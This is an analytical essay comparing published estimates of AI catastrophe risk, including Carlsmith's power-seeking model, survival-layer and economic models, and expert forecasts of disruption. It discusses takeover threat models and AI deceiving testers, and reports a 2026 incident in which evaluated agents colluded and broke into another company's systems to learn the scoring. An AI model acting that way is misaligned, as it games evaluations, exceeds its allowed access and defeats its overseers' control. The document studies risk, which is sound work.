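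The statement contains no new estimates for war, terrorism, dystopia or other damage without loss of control, so readers can't use it to update the 46%. The 15% from 2026 covers only one part of the danger, over a much shorter period than the 46% from 2023, so comparing the two could mislead a reader into thinking that Christiano had become less worried.

Christiano returned to the subject in November, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He added that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed, without precautions that slowed them down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

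Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned this into a point estimate, but the remark itself is looser. In terms of ratios, the board member's September estimate of 4% was already more like 10% than 1%, since 4% is four times as large as 1% and 10% is only two and a half times as large as 4%. He may well have raised his estimate, since Constantin lists developments that had changed the board member's view, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. But the two statements don't show that his estimate rose from 4% to 10%.

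In the interview, Christiano also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his message as a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If that 50% applied to superintelligence arriving within the year, the one-year risk at full speed would be one third of 50%, or about 17%, which fits "significantly more than" 10%. The lower figure of about 10% allows for the possibility that developers slow down.

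News coverage tends to drop the distinction between losing control of AI and people dying. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) cited Christiano's September statement as support for another researcher's warning about extinction. Christiano had written that "most people could die" if people lost control of superintelligence. He gave no probability for this outcome, which is also less severe than extinction.

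### Estimates that merge the causes

Such errors are easy to correct because Christiano gave separate numbers. Many other well-known estimates are a single number that may cover several causes.

Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization includes both loss of control and misuse. He combined the risk of the AI model itself going wrong with the risk of people, organisations or states doing something wrong with it. In July 2023 he had put the risk of things going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%" (Fortune, 2023), again without separating the causes.

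In September 2025, Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, when asked about his P(doom), gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well". He said he hated the term. The two percentages add up to 100%, leaving no room for a future that is merely disappointing, or one that is terrible for twenty years and then recovers. Either he was speaking loosely or each phrase covers a wide range of outcomes. Neither reading supports treating the 25% as the probability of one exact event.

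Other people then described the event more exactly than he had.

| Source | Event attached to the 25% | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's answer | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Windows Central, on the question he was asked | AI "ends in disaster" | None |
| Axios | AI destroys humanity | None |
| TechRadar | A "society-ending disaster" | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human extinction | The next few decades |

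Axios explained P(doom) as the destruction of humanity in its own words, not Amodei's. Windows Central reproduced a milder version of the question. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described a society-ending disaster and then listed threats to social systems, existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes, so its version covers both loss of control and severe disruption.

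The largest change appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which announced AIRO, a set of risk forecasts made by AI models. The announcement states that Amodei estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades and links to the Axios report. His quoted answer mentions neither extinction nor a deadline.

The change matters because the Forecasting Research Institute used the figure to show how widely forecasts differ, contrasting it with experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people by 2050. Anyone who gives extinction within a few decades a 25% chance must give such a catastrophe about the same chance or more, so the restated figure implies that Amodei's estimate is more than ten times the experts'. But if much of his 25% was for dictatorship, disempowerment or lasting economic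 ruin, his estimate for the experts' event could be far lower. He and the experts may still disagree widely, but we can't tell by how much from the Axios interview.

Yoshua Bengio's 20% has a known structure, which makes it easier to take apart. Besides his 50% for human-level AI and his more than 50% for a large-scale attack by AI or people, he gave an estimate for defence. In the 2023 interview he thought the chance of holding off such attacks was good but "maybe 50 per cent". This supplies the further allowance needed to get from more than 25% down to 20%:

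P(catastrophe) = 50% × P(attack, given human-level AI) × 50% = 20%.

The chance of an attack would have to be 80%, which fits "more than 50%". If it were exactly 50%, the product would be only 12.5%. Bengio described these numbers as inputs and may not have multiplied them this way, but they are consistent with his answer.

The 80% covers both AI systems turning on people and people using AI against each other. Someone who expected all the attacks to come from human criminals and armies could give the same figure as someone who expected them all to come from AI systems. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* prints Bengio's 20% without the inputs, so its readers cannot tell that the figure includes misuse.

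### What a merged figure can show

Some information is recoverable. Let M be someone's probability that at least one of two things happens: a catastrophe through loss of control (L) or a catastrophe in which people keep control (O). Then

P(L) ≤ M, P(O) ≤ M, and P(L) + P(O) ≥ M.

If Amodei's 25% covers both kinds of catastrophe and nothing else, it has these consequences:

| Quantity | What the 25% implies |
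|---|---|
| Chance that neither kind happens | 75% |
| Chance of catastrophe through loss of control | Anywhere from 0% to 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe without loss of control | Anywhere from 0% to 25% |
| The larger of those two chances | At least 12.5% |
| Chance that most people die in such a catastrophe | Anywhere from 0% to 25% |

A low merged figure is more informative about someone's estimate for takeover than a high one. If someone gives 1% to all AI catastrophes combined, their estimate for takeover cannot exceed 1%. Someone who gives 60% may still think takeover is very unlikely, if most of that figure comes from war or dictatorship.

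One more estimate from the same person greatly narrows what their total could mean. If Christiano had published only his 46% total and his 22% for takeover, readers could subtract to find a 24% chance that the future goes irreversibly wrong without a takeover. They would still need his 9% figure to know how much of that 24% involves most people dying, and his 11% figure to separate takeovers that kill most people within ten years from other takeovers.

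Other people's proportions aren't evidence of how much of his 25% Amodei assigns to takeover. Applying Christiano's proportion, 48%, would give a 12% chance of takeover. Using the proportions of the commenter who gave 24% and 31% would give about 19%. Both results are within the possible range.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Amodei gave a range of 10–20% in July 2023 and an estimate of 25% in September 2025. He may have become more worried about AI systems escaping control or about governments misusing them. Or his view may not have changed, since 25% is the top of the 10–25% range he had given elsewhere.

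### Extinction without loss of control

Even if Amodei had given a 25% chance of human extinction, his estimate for loss of control would still be unknown, because misuse can cause extinction too.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts omnicides by who, if anyone, intended them. Omnicide means the killing of all or almost all humans, so it is slightly broader than extinction. It can be unintentional, or intended by states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself. The paper includes a near-future story for each category, and people lose control of AI in some of the stories but not in others.

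| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Do people lose control of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate work and politics. Solar panels replace farms, and people starve. | Yes, gradually |
| States | Countries program drone fleets to retaliate whenever a rival crosses a line. Small violations escalate into a global war. | Partly. The drones follow rules that people wrote, but leaders find it very hard to stop them. |
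| Institutions | Robotics companies revolt against governments. One releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its employees. | No |
| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until it works. | No |
| AI | Two AI systems seize the internet and win a war. Years later they use the remaining people as raw material. | Yes |

The story about individuals is the clearest case of possible extinction without loss of control. The killers and their AI systems share a goal, so better alignment would only make the systems more useful to them. In the pathogen story, a company wanted to protect its staff and gain something to bargain with, but the negotiation failed and most humans died. This story supports a weaker conclusion because the vaccine could leave some employees alive.

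In the story where nobody intends to kill, loss of control still leads to mass death. Robots earn more by producing solar power than food, and people no longer have the money or the votes to object. Some protest violently and the machines kill them, but most of the rest die of hunger or other side effects. An estimate that counted only deliberate attacks by AI would leave out this scenario.

These stories show only that the routes are conceivable. Critch and Tsimerman wrote them for people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and did not assign them probabilities. Several steps are doubtful. For example, the terrorists succeed because practicing in simulation removes every point of failure from their worldwide attack. The simulation would also have to predict correctly what the defenders would do.

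The five categories cover every possible omnicide, but one event can fit several of them. To prevent double counting, Critch and Tsimerman put each event in the first category that fits, with AI last. They also count a killing as intentional even if somebody meant to kill only some of the victims. If two states went to war and their AI systems then seized power and killed the survivors, the taxonomy would assign the event to states, because the states meant to kill some of the victims and their category comes before AI. Christiano's list would count the same event as an AI takeover. Two people who agreed on how likely this scenario was could therefore report different probabilities for deaths caused by AI if they classified it differently.

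## Estimating loss of control step by step

Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% but did not set out the steps that would lead to one, so a reader who thinks the number is too high can't tell which part of his reasoning to dispute. Other estimators divide the path to loss of control into stages, give each stage a probability and combine them. If three things must all happen, the rule is

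P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Every probability after the first is conditional on everything earlier in the chain, which people often forget when they fill in the numbers.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

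| Step | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
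| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Without the last step the product is 5.4%, which is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of losing control by this route, whether or not the result is a catastrophe.

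His numbers reflect his doubts about each step. The incentives might be weak if collections of specialised tools, none of which makes long-range plans, could do most of the work. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. He thought ordinary testing would reveal many faults unless the system deceived its testers. He also expected smaller accidents to put people on their guard before a trillion-dollar one. An AI system could do a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and still be far from controlling the world.

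Carlsmith treated the total as tentative. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he used the highest values he found plausible, he got about 40%. The estimate excludes misuse and anything after 2070.

In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He explained why in a later essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Dividing his original 5% by the 65% chance that anyone could build APS systems gives a risk of about 8% once such systems are possible. This implied that if he met a machine that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92% confident that things would turn out all right. When he imagined that moment, he expected to be much more frightened than that. If his 65% stayed the same, a total above 10% means the risk once such systems are possible is above 15%.

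Carlsmith was unsure whether new evidence justified the change. He allowed that he may simply have been wrong in 2021.

### What the reviewers changed

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he gave the six steps 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, thought the risk was substantially lower than Carlsmith did. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he put the chance of APS systems being possible by 2070 at only 25%, accepted Carlsmith's 80% for incentives, and suggested halving the chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

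Putting some of these numbers into Carlsmith's chain, and leaving his others alone, has the following effects.

| Change to Carlsmith's inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.1% |
| Aschenbrenner's 25% for building APS systems | 2.0% |
| That 25%, plus 50% for disempowerment being a catastrophe | 1.0% |
| Soares's 90% for the difficulty of alignment | 12% |
| That 90%, plus Soares's 95% for damage growing into disempowerment | 27% |
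| All six of Soares's numbers | 69% |

Two of Aschenbrenner's inputs and one of Soares's are enough to make the answer range from 1% to 12%, though none of the three is extreme by itself. Small disagreements also compound when they all go in the same direction. Cutting each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by about a third reduces the answer to about a tenth of its original value, because 0.68⁶ is about 0.1.

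Mild doubt at each step isn't enough to produce a very low total. The philosopher David Thorstad, another reviewer, gave an estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later called that too generous. If six steps were equally probable, each would need a probability below 8% to give that total. Thorstad also doubted that estimating the risk made methodological sense.

### Listing the ways to survive

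Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They list four ways in which humanity could survive and estimate the chance that all of them fail:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
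- **Oversight:** some powerful systems do have such a goal, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The three philosophers treat these as four layers of protection. For each layer, they estimate how likely it is to work if the earlier layers have failed, then multiply the four chances of failure.

| Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
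| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist in the bottom row puts the chance of destruction 6,561 times higher than the optimist in the top row does. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to the chance of survival, which is 99.99% for the optimist and 34% for the pessimist.

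The arithmetic has the same form as Carlsmith's, because destruction still requires several things to happen together. But here a sceptic who expects humanity to survive must say which layer will hold, and can't just call the story of disaster speculative. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must also be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the total chance of destruction below 5%.

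Cappelen and colleagues see problems with every layer. A ban requires rivals to give up large rewards together, and an AI that doesn't care about people may still compete with them for energy and resist control. Their argument against oversight depends heavily on its time span of a few thousand years. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. A reader interested in 2070 could accept this argument and still expect oversight to work until then.

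Their total also measures the chance of "destruction", which differs from loss of control. "Destruction" includes near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful choice, and it can include terrorists using powerful AI to kill everyone. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but people still run their own lives.

### Growiec and Prettner's four components

Two economists use a model in which the steps do not form a single chain. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that could do all economically valuable work better than people. They then define four probabilities:

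- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within the chosen period.
- p₂ is the chance that it takes over the important decisions, given that it arrives.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing, given a takeover.
- p₄ is the chance that it is not corrigible, given a takeover by AI with good goals. A corrigible system can correct its goals when circumstances change or when they turn out to be flawed.

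Doom here means extinction or permanent disempowerment, and there are two routes to it. Either the AI in charge has bad goals from the start, with probability p₁p₂p₃, or it begins with good goals and later goes wrong without correcting itself, with probability p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. No future can follow both routes, so the probabilities add:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

One of the paper's illustrations uses 0.95, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8.

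| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI does not arrive | 0.05 | 5% |
| It arrives, but people keep making the decisions | 0.95 × 0.2 | 19% |
| It takes over with bad goals | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 61% |
| It takes over with good goals but is not corrigible | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 12% |
| It takes over with good goals and is corrigible | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 3% |

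The two bad outcomes add up to 73%. Multiplying the four inputs gives 49%, which is too low because it leaves out cases where an AI has bad goals but is corrigible. In this model, people can't interfere after a takeover, so bad goals are enough for doom. A good outcome also requires corrigibility, so including that condition raises the estimated risk.

The estimate depends on the model's structure as well as its inputs. Four inputs of 50% give 19% in this model but 6.25% in the survival-stories method, where each added layer is another chance of survival.

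The model also separates loss of control from doom. The probability of takeover is p₁p₂, which is 76% in the example above. Two of the paper's other illustrations have similar totals for doom, 20% and 15%, but the chance of takeover is 30% in one and 80% in the other. In the second, machines probably end up in charge and probably treat people well. For someone who objects to any loss of control, the relevant figure is p₁p₂ rather than the total.

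Growiec and Prettner chose inputs that roughly reproduce well-known people's P(doom) figures, but they warn readers not to attribute the inputs to those people. Their model leaves out accidents and misuse, so AI poses no existential risk in it without a takeover.

### How multiplying steps goes wrong

Critics of multi-step estimates say that adding steps lowers the estimate whatever the subject. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who gives each step about 50% to look reasonably uncertain will get 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six. Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and worried that the format had produced most of the result.

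Soares's own estimate fell when the argument was split into more steps. He first gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% for a three-step version, which multiply to 77%. With six steps he got 69%, although he had not changed his mind about anything. He took this as a sign that he had set his later numbers too low.

Carlsmith had also tried the three-step version. His inputs were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to his original answer. But he had tried to keep his versions consistent, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the number of steps did not influence him.

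He replied that some claims really do need many things to go a certain way. If someone predicts that a shark will eat you during a lightning strike just after you win the lottery, you should count all three events. Reducing an argument to one or two steps can hide how much it assumes, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He thought the argument needed at least three separate claims: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

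Soares agreed that some arguments are chains, but objected that Carlsmith had made only disaster into one, when survival can be a chain too. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of getting all three is 22.5%, which seems to leave a 77.5% chance of disaster. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. If they had a 40% chance of doing so, and were certain to survive with all three, the total chance of survival would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 40%, or 53.5%. If someone writes out both chains and the totals for disaster and survival don't add up to 100%, something is wrong with the inputs.

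**Related safeguards.** Treating safeguards as independent can make the risk look much too small. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 20% chance of failing. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail 4% of the time. But one cause, such as an AI that is good at deceiving its testers, could defeat both. Say there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be a skilled deceiver, in which case each safeguard fails 80% of the time. Otherwise each fails 5% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 20% of the time overall, but both now fail with probability

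20% × 80% × 80% + 80% × 5% × 5% = 13%.

The correct probability that oversight fails, given that alignment has failed, is therefore 13% ÷ 20%, or 65%. A person who enters 20% there is using the wrong input, though the formula is correct. Cappelen and colleagues ask for the conditional probability and point out that an AI in conflict with people would be harder to oversee.

**Conditions that are hard to imagine.** People find it hard to estimate the probability of a step as though the earlier steps had already happened. *Predictable updating about AI risk* gives the example of a person who is 80% sure that a future AI model will be "scary smart". Before seeing the model, they put the chance of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, for a total of 18%. If they met a scary smart model, they would be frightened enough to raise the 20% to 50%. Using 50% from the start gives 80% × 50% + 20%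 × 10%, or 42%.

Assuming that earlier steps have happened does not always make later ones more likely. Aschenbrenner argued that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and would probably win. The systems that took over would then tend to be ones whose goals seemed harmless enough to tolerate, so a takeover would be less likely to be catastrophic. Carlsmith disagreed because he expected most takeovers to happen despite determined human resistance.

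**Missing routes.** A catastrophe can also happen when one of the listed steps is false. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He later told Soares that he did not think they made up more than half of the risk. Even if they made up half, his 5% would rise only to 10%, so missing routes can't explain most of the gap between his estimate and Soares's.

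### Where high and low estimators part

Soares's total is about thirteen times Carlsmith's. The steps on how hard alignment is and whether damage grows into disempowerment together account for a factor of more than five. The step on incentives explains little of the difference, since Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner both gave it 80% and Soares gave it 100%.

#### The case for near-certainty

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems by training and do not design the goals that result. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. In his 2021 review, Soares compared this to evolution, which selected humans for having children, yet humans invented condoms. If a company caught its AI planning to kill people and retrained it until the plans no longer appeared, the company might only have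 taught the system to hide them.

He also argued that power comes mainly from thinking. An AI with an internet connection could earn money, hire people and order materials from laboratories. If it understood proteins well enough, it could design microscopic machines that would spread unnoticed through the human population and then kill everyone at once. A design that is 90% right would not do 90% of the damage, so AI could go from fairly harmless to unstoppable with little in between, and few disasters would be large enough to alarm the world but small enough for humanity to survive.

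Growiec and Prettner, drawing on the book, write that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try because an AI in control would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. Soares thought this would end badly if alignment took longer than the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, even if alignment was not extraordinarily difficult. He expected that period to be chaotic, with companies and governments persuading themselves that their systems looked safe because rivals were about to deploy something worse.

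If all this is right, the later steps should each have a probability above 90%, since the same few facts make all of them likely. Carlsmith objected mainly to the sudden jump. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one crossed the Atlantic. If AI improves in a similar way, researchers can study and correct weaker systems first. He also thought that the head of an AI company who saw a system planning to kill everyone would do much more than order another round of training.

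Soares's estimate of humanity's chance of survival came mostly from the possibility that advanced AI would arrive later than he expected, and he gave much better odds if it arrived after 2070. His near-certainty of catastrophe therefore depends on somebody building such systems fairly soon.

#### The case for near-zero

LeCun rejects the assumption that intelligent machines would seek power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution. Humans descend from social animals that competed for rank and had to survive to reproduce. AI systems have no such history, and intelligence alone does not create the urge.

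LeCun has since added an engineering argument. He thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a good model of the physical world, so making them larger won't produce a sudden leap. He thinks the machines that eventually do reach it will pursue objectives that engineers give them, within limits that engineers build in. Nobody could have proved a jet engine safe before inventing one, but engineers made jet engines very reliable through years of testing and repair. He expects AI to become reliable in the same way, and he expects people not to build a design they find dangerous. If a criminal builds one anyway, he expects defenders with more resources to have AI too.

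On a view like LeCun's, the total can fall below 0.01% because several of the conditional probabilities are tiny. Growiec and Prettner illustrate his view with a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and 1% for each of the other three inputs. Raising the 50% to 100% doubles the total from 0.01% to 0.02%. If the chances of takeover and bad goals then rise from 1% to 10% each, the total reaches 1.1%. Evidence of systems escaping control would therefore be a much stronger argument against an estimate like LeCun's than fast progress in AI is.

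The usual reply is that an AI that plans well may seek money, computing power and freedom from interference without any urge to dominate, because they help with almost any goal. LeCun would answer that only careless engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. His case then depends on every developer being careful, including those in a hurry. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to drive the gradual handover of decisions to AI, which doesn't require the AI to want anything.

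#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The evidence is clearest on whether people can build such systems. The forecasts that Growiec and Prettner collected for transformative AI range from 2027 to 2047, and in April 2026 the median on the prediction platform Metaculus was 2032. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Aschenbrenner's estimate of 25% by 2070 now looks much too low, and so does Carlsmith's 65%. Companies also sell AI agents that plan and act, which largely settles whether there are incentives to build such systems. Treating both steps as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other four numbers gives 9.9%, almost double his original estimate.

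Early arrival also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument about the later steps, because he expected APS systems to come well after other very capable AI, when researchers would have more experience and better tools.

The most important new evidence on alignment comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

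The incident counts against the idea that dangerous behaviour requires an evolved urge to dominate, because the agents broke into another company's systems just to get a marking scheme. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls relying on a similar idea in January 2025, when his main argument was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now says his arguments from that time were among the first that people think of, and that others have long had answers to them. He remains very uncertain about the size of the risk.

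The break-in also bears on Aschenbrenner's argument about correction. He found it implausible that many AI systems would all fail in the same way and work together against people, and he expected rival systems to keep each other in check, as rival countries do. Hundreds of agents did work together in July 2026, but they all came from one company, so the incident is weak evidence on whether, for example, American and Chinese military systems would cooperate. Carlsmith also replied that AI systems could leave people powerless without cooperating, since humans constantly compete with each other and chimpanzees are still powerless against them.

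Whether warnings help is harder to judge. In 2021 Soares predicted that society would waste any warning it got, noting that a pandemic costing some $10 trillion had not ended risky research on viruses. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought people were far too cautious about new technology, since regulators had paused a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects. After the break-in, OpenAI spoke of a "warning shot", public concern rose sharply, and California sued the company in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. Companies were still building more capable systems in early December, so Soares's prediction has held up better so far, though the damage was tiny compared with the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's argument.

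No AI system has yet kept power against an organised human effort to take it back, so the step from serious damage to disempowerment still rests on argument. Evidence may never settle the last step, because that step is partly a question of values. Aschenbrenner imagined an AI that took over to maximise economic output, and he thought it might do better than present-day society even if it neglected opera. Carlsmith guessed that he would not like that world very much. He expected that once a powerful machine pushed economic output as far as it could go, higher output would no longer bring higher human welfare.

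## Estimating catastrophic social disruption

Unlike an AI takeover, severe social disruption has happened many times. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, two world wars killed tens of millions, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Forecasters can use such cases to estimate how often societies break down and how they recover. If AI causes a breakdown, people will survive to check whether the forecast was right.

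Disruption is harder to define than extinction because it comes in degrees and its size depends on what one measures. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, cites an estimate that the Soviet collapse caused 3 million excess deaths in Russia over ten years. That averages 300,000 a year, and at that rate the collapse would not meet a threshold of a million deaths in a single year. One of the group's forecasters noted that life expectancy in the United States may have risen during the Great Depression. Disruption can also end, so a forecaster has to decide whether two years without a working currency should count the same as twenty.

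### Thresholds for deaths, money and political change

Forecasters make disruption measurable by choosing thresholds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks on a five-level scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons in between.

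MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* classes a harm as "substantial" if it kills 1 to 99 people or costs $1–100 million. The political equivalent is systematic voter suppression. A "severe" harm kills up to a million people or brings down infrastructure across a region or a country. A "catastrophic" harm kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or damages civilisation in a way that is hard to quantify, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

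Any threshold that can be met by either a number of deaths or an amount of monetary damage implicitly equates each death with a sum of money. Three thresholds that forecasters have used for AI disasters imply very different sums.

| Threshold | Who used it | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion | Saeri and colleagues | $100,000 |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion | Metaculus | $10 million |
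| 50 deaths or $100 billion | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | $2 billion |

An event usually qualifies through deaths or financial losses, whichever threshold is easier to meet. Most events that meet the panel's definition will probably do so through deaths, because the crash of one full airliner kills more than 50 people, while $100 billion is over half the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Most that meet the Delphi study's definition will probably do so through financial losses, because a few bad weeks on the stock market can wipe out $100 billion, but very few events kill a million people. Two forecasters can therefore both predict "catastrophe" even if one is thinking of a market crash and the other of a plague.

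Political thresholds are even harder to compare with deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent authoritarian regime might be better grouped with 100 million deaths than with 1 million. Cremades (2026), describing a survey of emerging global risks in the journal *One Earth*, sets no numerical threshold for disruption. An event qualifies if it could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems such as food, energy or governance. This definition comes closest to what most people mean by social breakdown, but two judges could easily disagree about whether an event had met it.

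### A ladder of severity

The fullest recent set of forecasts comes from Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel includes AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute reweights the public's answers to represent the United States population.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using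 AI as a weapon.

If such an event happens at all, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

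Wave 9 leaves a wide gap between 50 deaths and 800 million, and an older estimate uses a threshold within it. In October 2024, seven Samotsvety forecasters considered which causes might directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. Six gave estimates for AI of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 10%. A simple average would give 17%.

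The forecaster who gave 40% showed the calculation. It starts with a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 70% chance of a million deaths if that happens. Without superintelligence, the chance of a million deaths from AI is 20%:

40% × 70% + 60% × 20% = 28% + 12% = 40%.

The 70% includes wars fought with AI as well as misuse and takeover, so it can't serve as an estimate for loss of control. The survey's categories also overlap. If a country fighting a third world war used a biological weapon that AI had invented, the group would count the event under AI, biological weapons and war.

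The group had much better evidence for natural pandemics than for AI. One forecaster counted four pandemics in the past century that were deadly enough, a rate of 4% a year, which implies a chance of 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, in any ten years. The group settled on 22%, with forecasts ranging from 10% to 30%. It had no comparable AI events to count, and its highest AI forecast was forty times its lowest.

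Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has a lower threshold for harm. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill 100 people or do $1 billion of damage before 2032.

| Event caused by AI | Period | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from a malfunction | Before 2032 | Metaculus users | 80% |
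| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | LEAP superforecasters | 70% |
| | | LEAP experts | 62% |
| | | LEAP public | 35% |
| More than 1 million deaths in one year | October 2024 to 2034 | Samotsvety | 10% |
| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2050 | LEAP experts | 2% |

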